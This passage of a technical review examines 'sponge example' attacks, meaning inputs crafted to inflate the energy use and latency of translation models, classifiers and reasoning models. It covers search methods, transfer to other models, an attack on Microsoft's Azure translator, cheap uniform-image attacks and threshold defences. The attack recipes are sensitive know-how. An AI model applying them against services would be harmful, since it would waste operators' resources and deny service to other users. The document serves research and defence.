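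Most of the energy in these tasks also seems not to depend on the text. In the simulator, natural text for CoLA used 505 millijoules at 15 characters and 511 at 50. Most of that energy probably goes to reading the model's weights from memory, which happens once per pass whether the text has 4 tokens or 15.

This fixed energy also helps explain why the headline figure fell from the first version of the paper to the second. Shumailov and colleagues reported increases of up to 200 times in the first version. At 15 characters, the simulator in that version estimated 4.3 millijoules for natural CoLA text and 87 for the best sponge text, a factor of 20. The revised estimates are 505 and 584 millijoules, a factor of 1.16. The sponge text adds about 80 millijoules in both versions, but the revised baseline includes about 500 millijoules that the first omitted. In its results, the first version also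 presents the factor of 20 as GPU energy, although it is the ratio of two simulator estimates.

The WSC result is harder to explain. The task also uses RoBERTa and has no output loop, but a 50-character sponge text raised simulated energy by a factor of 14.2, compared with 1.5 for CoLA. Token inflation alone can't account for this. A likely reason is that the software runs the model several times per text, once for each phrase the pronoun might refer to, and that strange strings produce many such phrases. Shumailov and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

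The German and Russian translators had the largest increases after the search. The WMT18 German model normally took 0.27 seconds and 28 joules to translate a 15-character text. With a sponge text, it took 7.25 seconds and 875 joules. (The paper labels these times as milliseconds, but the GPU would then have drawn about 120,000 watts, and its limit was 250.)

The simulator estimates suggest that the WMT16 German model stopped translating sponge texts only when it reached a maximum length. Sponge texts used 48,446 millijoules with a standard deviation of 0.06, while natural texts used 1,572 with a standard deviation of 302. A separate search with a tenth of the rounds ended at 48,447. Different texts would be unlikely to use almost the same energy unless the software had cut off all their translations at the same point. The French results varied much more, so that search probably didn't reach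 the limit.

If this is right, the factor of about 30 depends largely on the maximum output length the operator chose, and doubling that length would roughly double the factor. Gu and colleagues make the same point about later attacks that run to the limit. They cite a survey of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than ordinary translations.

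The survey of public models comes from the NMTSloth study. NMTSloth is a later attack that also delays the end-of-sequence token but starts from an ordinary sentence. Gu and colleagues report that changing a single character or token raised energy use by 86 to 3,052 per cent on a CPU and by 68 to 1,532 per cent on a GPU. On a phone, the altered sentences drained more than 30 times as much battery as normal ones. A filter that rejects strings of slashes would therefore stop the texts from the 2020 search but not every text that lengthens a translation.

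### Random strings

Random strings took more GPU energy to process than natural text in every test. For CoLA and MNLI at 50 characters, they raised energy use by factors of 1.86 and 1.95, compared with 2.06 and 2.16 for strings found by a genetic algorithm. An attacker would therefore gain little by running the algorithm in these cases. Shumailov and colleagues compare random text to barrage jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out a radio band with noise.

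For the German translators, the search made a much larger difference. Random strings multiplied GPU energy use by about 1.4 to 1.6, and sponge texts multiplied it by about 28 to 31. Strange spelling alone increased the number of input tokens, but texts that prolonged the translation were rare, so the attacker had to search for them.

### Texts made for another translator

A blind attacker has to use texts found by searching on a different model. To test this kind of attack, Shumailov and colleagues found sponge texts for the WMT16 German model and sent them to three other translation models. The table gives the energy increases. For a rough comparison, the last column repeats the main experiment's result for random strings.

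| Target | GPU | CPU | Simulated ASIC | Random strings, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (WMT16), the source model | 40.94 | 33.61 | 35.62 | 1.55 |
| English to French (WMT14) | 2.81 | 2.18 | 2.52 | 2.72 |
| English to German (WMT18) | 1.75 | 2.54 | 1.93 | 1.36 |
| English to Russian (WMT19) | 2.68 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 2.76 |

Energy use and time increased by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3 on the other translators and 26 to 43 on the source model. The GPU figure of 41 is higher than the 28 in the main experiment mostly because the natural texts used less energy in this experiment.

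The transferred texts did little better than random strings, and for Russian they did slightly worse on the GPU. The natural texts and the number of search rounds differed between the two experiments, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. Still, the pattern suggests that token inflation carries over between translators but the delay of the end-of-sequence token mostly does not, even to the other German model, which translates the same language pair. A blind attacker could probably skip the search and send random characters.

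Changing the hardware made much less difference than changing the model, which confirms that lengthening token sequences needs no special hardware. Even the CPU took 13.6 seconds to process a sponge text and half a second to process a natural one.

### The Azure translator

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's commercial Azure translator without knowing what model or hardware it used. They fixed the input at 50 characters and used response time as the fitness score. They ran the search four times, each time with a pool of 500 texts for 50 rounds, or about 25,000 queries per run.

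All four runs found texts that took far longer than normal. The slowest response took about 6 seconds, about 6,000 times the 1-millisecond average for natural text. Azure's own reported times also showed the delay, so the network was not the cause. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long. Azure gave its translations of the sponge texts confidence scores above 0.9, so a filter for low-confidence output would have missed them.

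The factor of 6,000 depends heavily on the 1-millisecond baseline, which is surprisingly low. The team's own GPU took 90 to 310 milliseconds on natural texts less than a third as long. Azure may have returned stored answers for the natural texts, or the figure may be in the wrong units. If an ordinary translation took 100 milliseconds, the slow-down would be 60-fold, which would still be a serious weakness and would be closer to the team's other results.

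Azure appears to have stored answers. Response times rose and fell from round to round, which the team never saw on its own machines, and varied greatly within the pool. The team suspects that when it sent a slow text again, Azure answered almost at once, so the search would have dropped that text. The search still succeeded, though it had to keep finding new texts.

The team had no access to Microsoft's servers, so they could not measure energy use. They inferred from their laboratory results that it had probably also risen by a factor in the thousands. This inference is weak because, in the laboratory, one processor handled one text at a time, and energy and time rose together. In a data centre, a request may spend part of its response time waiting in a queue, which uses little energy, and one GPU may process several customers' requests at once. If the baseline came from stored answers,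 the comparison is also between a full translation and a simple look-up. The long outputs make it almost certain that energy use rose, but they don't show by how much.

To limit the harm, the team paid for the service and sent only valid requests. They worked at night in the data centre's time zone, when cooling is easier, and submitted one text at a time. Their inputs were far shorter than the service's limit of 10,000 characters, and they expect longer inputs would have had a larger effect.

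The researchers then reported the problem to Microsoft and gave the Azure team a draft of the paper. They stress that other providers probably have the same weakness. They also worked with Microsoft to add sponge examples to the catalogue of attacks that became MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020).

The catalogue entry that now names sponge examples, "Resource-Intensive Queries", dates only from 30 March 2026. In the July 2026 release, MITRE rates it "Feasible", while other entries are rated "Demonstrated" or "Realized". "Denial of AI Service", a separate entry rated "Demonstrated", also covers inputs that force a system to do large amounts of useless computation. An attack like the one on Azure could fall under either entry, depending on whether the attacker wants to run up a bill or keep other customers out.

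### A cut-off based on ordinary inputs

Lengthening the output has since become the main way to attack generative language and vision-language models. In their 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues describe prompts that make language models write 2 to 13 times as much, and altered images that make vision-language models write about 8 times as much. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so an attacker has even more text to lengthen.

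Shumailov and colleagues propose a simple protection. Before deployment, the operator measures how much time or energy natural inputs need, and sets a threshold. The system stops processing any input that exceeds it and returns an error message.

This cut-off would have worked well on the paper's own German texts. If the operator of the WMT16 model set the threshold five standard deviations above the average for natural text, at about 3,080 millijoules, the system would stop a sponge text after it had used 6 per cent of the energy it would otherwise use. An attacker could still make every request use about twice the average energy, but not 31 times the average.

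However, those texts were all 15 characters long, and a real service accepts inputs of very different lengths. A 10,000-character document is 200 times as long as one of the team's 50-character Azure inputs. If the energy used by an ordinary translation grows in proportion to its length, a threshold high enough for the document would also allow a 50-character sponge text to use 200 times the normal energy. The threshold therefore has to rise with the length of the input, which suits translation because a translation is usually about as long as the original.

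Even then, some legitimate texts would use unusually large amounts of energy. A list of part numbers, chemical names or web addresses splits into many short tokens, and probably resembles a random string more than an ordinary sentence. For the French translator, the same five-standard-deviation rule gives a threshold of about 3,575 millijoules. An average random string used 4,962 millijoules, so the system would reject many of these legitimate texts. The sponge texts averaged 8,494 millijoules. The operator could raise the threshold to 6,000 millijoules and accept most of the random strings, but an attacker could then more than triple the normal energy use without triggering an error.

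For a general-purpose assistant, there is no such link between the length of a request and the length of a good answer. "Write a 3,000-word story" is a short prompt, and a short mathematical question can take thousands of tokens of reasoning. Gu and colleagues note that the operator has to set a limit on reasoning without knowing how hard the next legitimate question will be. A low limit mostly harms the users with the hardest questions.

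Counting output tokens is more reliable than measuring time or energy, which depend on the machine and its temperature, so a time or energy threshold from one server may be wrong for another. A limit on output tokens also directly limits the computation used to generate text, though not the computation used to process the prompt. Many translation models already have such a limit, but 500 or 600 tokens is much too high for a 15-character text.

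A firm limit applies to every input, so an attacker can't get around it by disguising a request, as they might with a detector. Gu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb, an attack on reasoning models, evaded the three detection methods in its developers' tests more than 98 per cent of the time. Asking the model to be brief isn't a substitute for a limit, because the model may ignore the instruction and a malicious user may be able to remove it.

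Shumailov and colleagues consider the cut-off sufficient in many cases where the danger is a drained battery, but not for a system that has to answer in time. A vehicle that receives an error message still lacks the information it needed, so its designers have to plan for the worst case and provide a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in the same lane while alerting the driver. The problem is milder for an online service, but an attacker can still keep sending requests just below the threshold, so the operator also needs to limit the total work each customer can demand.

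## Sponge images against image classifiers

Most image classifiers scale every picture to a fixed size and return a single label, so an attacker can't add steps and can only try to reduce the number of zero activations. Shumailov and colleagues tried this on seven classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their best images raised their simulator's energy estimate by 1 to 3 per cent.

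### Searching for a sponge image

A gradient search needs a score that changes smoothly with the pixels. A count of non-zero activations does not, because it jumps by one whenever a unit switches on or off. The team maximised the size of the activations instead:

maximise ‖a₁‖₂ + ‖a₂‖₂ + … + ‖a_L‖₂

Here a₁ is the list of activations in the first layer, a_L is the list in the last, and ‖a‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. The team used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that chooses each step using the gradients from the previous few steps. An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate these gradients.

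The norm is an imperfect substitute for a count of nonzero activations. Activations of 5, 0, 0 and 0 have a norm of 5, while 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a norm of 2, even though a chip can skip three values in the first set and none in the second. The gradient has the same bias because it weights each unit by its activation divided by the norm, which gives the most weight to strongly active units and none to units at zero. The search can therefore activate a unit at zero only as a side effect of changing pixels to increase other activations.

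Cinà and colleagues later used the same norm to tamper with a model's training, and found that it made the activations larger without increasing the share of non-zero ones. An attacker who can change only the pixels has less freedom to enlarge activations, because the weights and the range of pixel values are fixed. This may be why the norm still increased the share of non-zero activations for sponge images.

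The second method was the genetic algorithm from the text experiments, with estimated energy as the score. Shumailov and colleagues had to adapt it to images:

- To combine two parent images, the algorithm takes each pixel from one parent or the other according to a random mask.
- It then changes only 1 per cent of the pixels at random. Adding noise to the whole image reduced the density to that of pure noise, which activates few units, probably because it contains few of the features the network looks for.
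- It keeps images from at least 20 classes in the pool, because density depends on the class and the pool would otherwise lose its variety.

The team also tried rotating, transposing and rescaling the images, but this made no significant difference.

### Results on seven networks

The table compares the sponge images with ordinary ImageNet photographs. All energy figures come from the simulator. The density columns cover all values inside the network, and the "best attack" is whichever of the two methods led to higher energy use.

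| Network | Photographs (mJ) | Genetic algorithm | L-BFGS | Density, photographs | Density, best attack | Density, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | +0.1% | +3.1% | 0.869 | 0.896 | 0.981 |
| ResNet-50 | 160.6 | +0.2% | +2.6% | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.998 |
| ResNet-101 | 253.0 | +0.5% | +2.2% | 0.857 | 0.873 | 0.994 |
| DenseNet-121 | 147.2 | +1.6% | +3.6% | 0.804 | 0.826 | 0.829 |
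| DenseNet-161 | 282.3 | +1.7% | +2.2% | 0.751 | 0.764 | 0.811 |
| DenseNet-201 | 234.9 | +2.1% | +1.2% | 0.781 | 0.794 | 0.863 |
| MobileNet v2 | 85.1 | −0.7% | +2.9% | 0.873 | 0.890 | 0.996 |

The genetic algorithm did worse than L-BFGS on every network except DenseNet-201, and MobileNet used less energy on the images it produced than on the average photograph. This matters because only the genetic algorithm works without access to the model's internals. Even so, it had exact energy estimates in this test, whereas a black-box attacker would have to rely on noisy measurements.

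ResNet-18 shows why the increases are so small. The L-BFGS images raised the density of the values that come out of a ReLU from 0.596 to 0.685, which is 15 per cent more non-zero values. Energy rose only from 51.7 to 53.4 millijoules, or 3 per cent. The difference arises because a network also produces many values that have not passed through a ReLU, such as the sums from each convolution, and these are almost never zero. If none of them were zero, the share of values that come from a ReLU would be

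(1 − 0.869) / (1 − 0.596) = 0.32

The same calculation for the sponge images gives 0.33. The attack can therefore affect only about a third of the values that the simulator counts, and an increase of 0.089 in their density raises the overall density by only about 0.03.

This share depends on the chip's design. Some chips perform the convolution, normalisation and ReLU in one step, without storing the values in between. The same image would probably raise their energy use by a larger percentage.

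### How many units an image can activate

The upper limits in the table come from interval bound propagation, which works through the network layer by layer. Suppose a unit reads two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes −2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. The sum is at most −0.5, when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, so ReLU returns zero for every image. If the constant were −0.5, the sum could reach 0.5, and the activation would lie between 0 and 0.5. The next layer then takes this range as its input.

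The limit is loose because the method treats every range as independent. If one unit computes x₁ − 0.5 and another computes 0.5 − x₁, the method counts both as potentially active, but no image can activate both at once.

For ResNet-18 the limit is 0.981, so only about 2 per cent of the values are certain to be zero. The attack covered about a quarter of the distance between ordinary photographs and this limit. For DenseNet-121 the limit is 0.829, and the attack covered almost 90 per cent of the distance, so a better search could hardly increase the network's energy use any further. On the other six networks, the attack covered at most a quarter of the distance, though part of the rest may be out of reach for any image.

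*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) gives two reasons why an attacker has trouble getting closer. The filters in the early layers respond to different patterns, so no single image suits them all, and the image's influence on the activations shrinks with depth. Shumailov and colleagues likewise saw most of the increase in density in the first few layers.

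### Costly photographs and transfer between networks

The density of ordinary photographs also varies with their subject. For ResNet-18, greenhouses and howler monkeys had the highest density, and wings and spotlights the lowest. Mostly the same classes had high density in other networks, especially within the ResNet and DenseNet families. An attacker could therefore raise energy use a little by sending real photographs from these classes. On ResNet-18, a photograph two standard deviations above the average uses about 2 per cent more energy, which is two-thirds of the increase from L-BFGS.

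Müller and Quiring found that this agreement extends to individual photographs. They ranked the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set by density on each of the seven networks and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.636, which means that two networks' rankings would put a pair of photographs in the same order about 82 per cent of the time. An attacker can therefore use one network to choose energy-intensive photographs to send to another.

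Optimised images transfer less reliably. Shumailov and colleagues tested the L-BFGS images on the seven networks and an eighth, GoogLeNet. Compared with photographs, images made for one ResNet or DenseNet usually raised the density of other networks in those families by 0.01 to 0.02, but had almost no effect on GoogLeNet. On MobileNet, images made for any other network lowered the density by about 0.01. The images produced a higher density than random noise on every network, by 0.01 to 0.06, but noise is an easy baseline because it produces a lower density than photographs. A blind attacker can expect to raise energy use by about 1 per cent on a similar network, and might reduce it on a different one.

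### Measuring a difference of a few per cent

An increase of 1 to 3 per cent is hard to measure on a real machine. A GPU processes one image too quickly for its energy counter to measure the energy used well. The chip also keeps switching between performance modes as it heats up and cools down, and Nvidia's documentation lists 15 of them. The standard deviation of the team's readings, already more than 15 per cent, grew as the GPU became hotter.

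The readings are not independent, because each image warms the chip for the next. If they were independent, averaging would help, and a standard statistical test would need about 400 readings of each type of image to detect a 3 per cent difference reliably, and about 1,600 for a 1.5 per cent difference.

The team had more success with a CPU. They ran MobileNet on photographs, random noise and sponge images in random order so that heat would affect all three equally. They let the temperature stabilise over about 30,000 images, then compared the readings with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the readings and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Once the temperature had stabilised, about 100 readings of each type were enough to show that the 1.5 per cent increase for sponge images was unlikely to be chance. Before that, about 300 were needed.

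Since standard CPU routines don't skip zeros, the increase probably comes from extra switching inside the circuits.

Shumailov and colleagues contradict themselves about their GPU readings. In the main text, they write that an appendix shows a statistically significant difference between the GPU readings for normal and sponge images. In that appendix, they write that they could not evaluate the GPU readings, and they report a test only for the CPU. They probably wrote "GPU" in the main text when they meant "CPU". Either way, the paper contains no evidence that sponge images increase energy use on a GPU.

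The most useful test would be to run sponge images on a chip that exploits zeros in a network's activations, such as Eyeriss. Müller and Quiring also name the neural processor in Samsung's flagship phones as an example. Neither team measured a sponge image on such a chip.

### A larger effect on a different simulator

In *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020) found much larger increases when they attacked the ImageNet classifier VGG16 and three small networks, one for handwritten digits and two for tiny colour images. They submitted their paper in April 2020, two months before the first version of *Sponge Examples*, and neither paper cites the other.

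Their objective approximates the count of non-zero activations directly. The search minimises

−(1/k) × Σ W × tanh(β × a) + c × (label loss)

where the sum runs over all activations a, k is the number of units, and W is larger for layers that take more time or energy on the target chip. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and β, which the team set between 15 and 22, makes the rise steep. With β at 20, an activation of 0 contributes 0, one of 0.05 contributes 0.76, and anything above 0.2 contributes practically 1. If W is 1, the activations 5, 0, 0 and 0 therefore score 1, while 1, 1, 1 and 1 score 4.

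The label loss penalises an image if the network no longer gives it the original label, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Keeping the label barely weakened the attack. On the digit network, searching without the penalty reduced activation sparsity by a factor of 1.85, but accuracy fell by 70 per cent. With c at 0.3, sparsity still fell by a factor of 1.83 and accuracy did not change.

To estimate the effect on Cnvlutin, the accelerator whose lanes skip zero activations, Krithivasan and colleagues built a simulator from its published description. The attack had two versions, one in which the changes to the image had to be too small to notice and one in which the attacker could change the pixels freely. The table gives the range across the four networks, with the average in brackets.

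| Changes to the image | Sparsity falls by a factor of | Run time rises by a factor of | Energy × run time rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small to notice | 1.16–1.52 (1.25) | 1.12–1.43 (1.19) | 1.18–1.67 (1.32) |
| Unlimited | 1.55–1.82 (1.70) | 1.37–1.59 (1.48) | 1.51–1.99 (1.79) |

The last column overstates the attack's strength because it counts the delay twice, once directly and once through the energy used in the extra time. Dividing the averages by the increase in run time gives an energy increase of about 11 per cent for the small changes and 21 per cent for the unlimited ones.

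Hardware partly explains why the measured increases in energy use differ. The L-BFGS images for ResNet-18 reduced sparsity after ReLU by a factor of 1.28, slightly more than the average for small changes in the table. Yet they raised energy use by only 3 per cent on the simulator that Shumailov and colleagues wrote, compared with about 11 per cent on the Cnvlutin simulator. Cnvlutin's run time depends mainly on the values entering each convolution, most of which have just passed through a ReLU, whereas Shumailov and colleagues' simulator also counts all the values that are almost never zero.

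On VGG16, Cnvlutin's run time closely followed the density of activations. Normally, 45 to 50 per cent of the network's activations are zero. The unlimited attack reduced this share by a factor of 1.79, to about 27 per cent. The number of non-zero activations therefore rose by a factor of about 1.4, and the run time rose by a factor of nearly 1.4. In the 600 milliseconds that the team allows a self-driving car to detect an obstacle, the chip could process 21 frames instead of nearly 30.

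When neither attack limited visible changes, the images from Krithivasan and colleagues also reduced sparsity more, by a factor of at least 1.55 compared with 1.04 to 1.28 for the L-BFGS images on the seven larger networks. One likely reason is that their objective rewards the number of active units instead of the size of the activations. Another is that the networks they attacked have only 6 to 16 layers, and an image has more control over a shallow network. Neither team tried both objectives on the same network, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

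The attack was much weaker on SparCE, a general-purpose processor with added instructions for skipping zeros. Run time rose by only 4 to 14 per cent in a simulator supplied by the chip's designers. Such a processor also spends time on loop counters and memory addresses, which it can't skip, so it gains less from skipping zeros.

An attacker without access to the model can make images for a substitute network and send them to the target. In a test on three other networks, such images reduced sparsity almost as much as images made for the target, but accuracy fell by nearly 60 per cent. To correct this, a second search queries the target and uses its confidence scores to restore the original label. On Cnvlutin, the resulting images increased run time by a factor of 1.24 to 1.5. The full procedure took 2 to 78 minutes per image.

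Setting activations below a threshold to zero had a negligible effect on the attack unless it also reduced accuracy on normal images. Even with a 5 per cent loss of accuracy, the threshold weakened the attack's effect on sparsity by only 6 to 8 per cent. Reducing the precision of the input image or compressing it worked no better. The team assumed that the attacker did not adapt to any of these defences, so they might weaken an adaptive attack even less.

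### Two attempts to repeat the 2020 results

Müller and Quiring wrote their own versions of both searches and ran them on the same seven networks, with 100 images for each. They measured activation density after ReLU but did not estimate energy. The table lists their densities beside the original ones.

| Network | Photographs, 2020 | Photographs, 2024 | Genetic algorithm, 2020 | Genetic algorithm, 2024 | L-BFGS, 2020 | L-BFGS, 2024 |
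|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.599 | 0.668 | 0.685 | 0.672 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.572 | 0.517 | 0.562 | 0.593 | 0.619 | 0.571 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.545 | 0.506 | 0.556 | 0.584 | 0.597 | 0.551 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.540 | 0.581 | 0.571 | 0.576 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.404 | 0.397 | 0.429 | 0.467 | 0.435 | 0.464 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.487 | 0.478 | 0.519 | 0.551 | 0.505 | 0.556 |
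| MobileNet v2 | 0.646 | 0.621 | 0.645 | 0.672 | 0.692 | 0.651 |

They report average differences of −0.038 for the genetic algorithm and 0.023 for L-BFGS (the published tables give about 0.01), and conclude that their set-up matches the original. The match is looser than these averages suggest. For L-BFGS, the differences on individual networks reach 0.05 in both directions and partly cancel out. This is comparable to the attack's effect in 2020, when it raised density by only 0.02 to 0.09.

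In the new test, the genetic algorithm raised density by 0.05 to 0.08 compared with photographs, whereas the original version had changed it by −0.01 to 0.03. If energy rises with density as it did in the 2020 simulations, processing the best images from the new test would use about 3 to 5 per cent more energy than processing photographs. The new test therefore supports the claim that sponge images reduce the number of zeros, and suggests that the original search could have been stronger.

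Searching for a sponge image uses far more energy than the image wastes. On ResNet-18, Müller and Quiring needed 27.5 minutes per image with L-BFGS. If their GPU drew 100 watts, the search used 165 kilojoules. A sponge image adds about 1.6 millijoules each time the simulated chip processes it, so the victim would have to process it about 100 million times to waste as much energy as the attacker used. The method therefore makes little sense for running up an electricity bill, though an attacker who wants to drain someone else's battery may not care how much energy the search uses.

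In *The SkipSponge Attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) wanted to compare their own attack, which changes a trained model's parameters, with earlier ones. They left out sponge images because they "failed to reproduce the results" and the complete code was not public. They don't say which networks or images they tried, or what results they obtained. They do say that sponge images increase energy use by at most about 3 per cent, but this summarises the 2020 paper and is not their own measurement.

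Shumailov and colleagues write that they released their attack code, sponge examples and simulator. Te Lintelo and colleagues obtained the simulator and used it for their own attack, so their complaint probably concerns the code for the searches. Müller and Quiring wrote their own search code, so their new test doesn't show whether the original code is complete. Neither team published a new energy estimate for optimised images on the seven networks, so the figure of 1 to 3 per cent still depends on the original simulations.

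## Why flat, single-coloured images work as well as optimised ones

An image of almost constant colour raises activation density about as much as one that a search program spent an hour producing. Müller and Quiring discovered this when they compared their optimised sponge images with the photographs in ImageNet's validation set that had the highest activation density. Both groups consisted of pictures with flat, single-coloured surfaces.

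Flatness was measured by moving a small window across each image, calculating the standard deviation of the pixels inside it at each position, and averaging the results. A low average means that neighbouring pixels are nearly the same. Across 1,000 random photographs, 100 images from the genetic algorithm and 100 from L-BFGS, flatter images had higher density on ResNet-18.

### From a flat surface to fewer zeros

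The explanation lies in a sequence of operations that these classifiers repeat many times: a convolution, then batch normalisation, then ReLU.

A convolutional filter responds to a particular pattern. For example, a filter might multiply three neighbouring pixels by −1, 0 and 1 and add the products. If the pixels have brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the output is 0.8, and if the order is reversed, it is −0.8. If all three are 0.5, the output is 0. A detailed photograph therefore produces outputs scattered widely on both sides of zero, while the outputs from a flat surface cluster close to zero. The exceptions are filters whose weights don't add up to zero, such as those that detect a colour, which give a constant output on a flat surface that can be well away from zero.

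Batch normalisation then shifts and rescales these outputs. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to keep the distribution of activations stable while a network learns. With it, they matched the performance of an ImageNet classifier using only 7 per cent of the training steps. For each channel, meaning all the outputs of one filter, the layer computes

bn(x) = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

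where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are numbers that the network learns. In a finished network, μ and σ² are running estimates from training and no longer change. The layer therefore divides the outputs of a flat image by the spread that was typical of the training images, and they stay close together. If it used the image's own spread instead, it would stretch them out again, and much of the effect would probably disappear.

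ReLU keeps the values for which bn(x) is positive. Setting the formula to zero and solving for x gives what Müller and Quiring call the zero threshold:

θ = μ − β√(σ² + ε) / γ

An output survives when it is greater than θ if γ is positive, or less than θ if γ is negative. The paper leaves out the negative case.

Suppose a channel has a threshold of −0.3 and its outputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0. If a flat image produces outputs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is six standard deviations below the mean, and practically every output survives. If a detailed image produces outputs with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is only 0.3 standard deviations below the mean, and about 62 per cent survive.

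With a threshold of +0.3, the flat image would lose almost all its outputs, while the detailed one would keep 38 per cent. A flat image therefore tends to make a channel's outputs either all nonzero or all zero. If a network had equal numbers of channels with positive and negative thresholds, both images would have an average density of 50 per cent, and flatness would give the attacker no advantage. If 70 per cent of the channels had the negative threshold, the flat image would have a density of 70 per cent and the detailed one about 55 per cent. The attack therefore depends on negative thresholds being more common than positive ones.

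### Evidence for the explanation

The thresholds depend only on a network's stored parameters, so Müller and Quiring could calculate them without processing any images. In several networks, they looked at the first ten places where batch normalisation precedes a ReLU and found that the thresholds were more often negative than positive.

The researchers then compared 100 sponge images made with L-BFGS, the 100 least dense photographs and 100 images of random noise on ResNet-18. For the sponge images, the early layers' outputs had a smaller spread and were closer to zero, and batch normalisation moved more of them above zero. On its own, this comparison shows only that flatness and density are correlated, because the researchers had selected the sponge images and photographs for their density.

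A second experiment varied flatness directly by drawing random pixel values from a normal distribution with a fixed mean and changing only its standard deviation. Small standard deviations gave the highest density on every network, which is much better evidence that flatness causes the increase.

In a ResNet, the increase in density in the early layers can carry over into later ones. Skip connections add the output of an earlier ReLU to the result of a later batch normalisation. With rare exceptions, the added values are zero or positive, so they can only increase the density.

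The class densities that Shumailov and colleagues reported for ResNet-18 are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Density was lowest for wings and spotlights and highest for greenhouses and howler monkeys. One would expect the opposite, since wings often appear against the sky and spotlights against a dark background, while greenhouses and monkeys are usually surrounded by leaves. The 2020 paper may have reversed the two ends of its list, or the relationship may be weaker for class averages than for single images. Müller and Quiring do not discuss the discrepancy.

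### Two cheap attacks

The simpler of their two attacks uses real photographs. The attacker runs a large collection through a network, measures the density for each and keeps those with the highest. The team chose the top 100 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

The other attack, called uniform sampling, draws every pixel value from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2/255, or two brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the image looks like a plain surface. The mean brightness made little difference, though the best value was black for four of the networks and dark grey for the other three. A standard deviation of zero would produce the same image every time, and a service could easily recognise the repeats.

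The table gives the average density after ReLU. "Best search" is whichever of the genetic algorithm (GA) and L-BFGS did better when Müller and Quiring repeated the original attacks.

| Network | Full-range noise | Photographs | Best search | Densest 100 photographs | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.672 (L-BFGS) | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.593 (GA) | 0.575 | 0.600 |
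| ResNet-101 | 0.473 | 0.506 | 0.584 (GA) | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.497 | 0.511 | 0.581 (GA) | 0.551 | 0.578 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.395 | 0.397 | 0.467 (GA) | 0.437 | 0.462 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.486 | 0.478 | 0.556 (L-BFGS) | 0.513 | 0.530 |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.564 | 0.621 | 0.672 (GA) | 0.669 | 0.684 |

Uniform sampling did best on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and MobileNet. On ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161, the best search beat it by 0.005 or less. The difference was substantial only on DenseNet-201, where uniform sampling achieved about two-thirds of the increase that L-BFGS did.

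The densest photographs were less effective than uniform sampling on every network. They still beat L-BFGS on the three ResNets and MobileNet, even though L-BFGS can change every pixel.

The increase in energy use is still small. If energy rises with density as it did in the 2020 simulations, ResNet-18 would use about 4 per cent more energy on a uniformly sampled image than on an ordinary photograph, compared with 3 per cent more for the original L-BFGS images.

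The attacks differ in how much computing time they need. The searches took between 23 and 136 minutes per image on a machine with an Nvidia A30 GPU. Finding the densest photographs took one pass through the whole collection, which lasted about 1 to 13 minutes depending on the network. Averaged over 100 images, that is less than 8 seconds each, but finding just one photograph would still take the full pass. Sampling took practically no time.

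An attacker who samples pixels therefore no longer uses far more energy than the victim wastes. Cinà and colleagues gave the resources needed for the searches as one reason to tamper with a model's training instead, and this reason is now weaker.

Uniform sampling also suits a blind attacker, because it needs neither the model's weights nor any measurements. Müller and Quiring found that images from both attacks also worked on networks they were not made for, which the researchers expected because all seven networks apply batch normalisation before ReLU. The original L-BFGS images transferred less reliably.

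A network without batch normalisation also has a threshold for each channel, set by the constant that the convolution adds to its sums. The tests on these seven networks don't show whether those thresholds are mostly negative.

### Why full-range noise lowers density

Uniform sampling and ordinary random noise both choose each pixel at random, but they usually have opposite effects on density. Noise that covers the full range of brightness gave a lower density than photographs on six of the seven networks, though the difference was very small on DenseNet-161. On DenseNet-201, noise gave a slightly higher density.

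Neighbouring pixels vary much more in full-range noise than in images made by uniform sampling. Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.29, or 74 brightness levels, which is 37 times as large as in uniform sampling. The spread of a first-layer filter's outputs grows in proportion, so a channel whose outputs have a standard deviation of 1 for full-range noise would have one of about 0.03 for the sampled images. With a threshold of −0.3, ReLU would keep 62 per cent of the outputs for full-range noise and practically all of them for the sampled images. Photographs usually fall in between because they contain both edges and smooth areas.

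A plain grey image contains even fewer recognisable features than noise, yet it activates more units than a photograph does. The lack of features therefore can't be the whole explanation for noise's low activation density, which Shumailov and colleagues attributed to it.

### Monitoring density to detect an attack

An operator could record the activation density for each input and treat unusually high values as a sign of an attack. Gu and colleagues list this among the defences against sponge examples and credit it to Müller and Quiring. However, Müller and Quiring did not test a monitor, and their results show why it would be hard to tell attacks from ordinary pictures this way.

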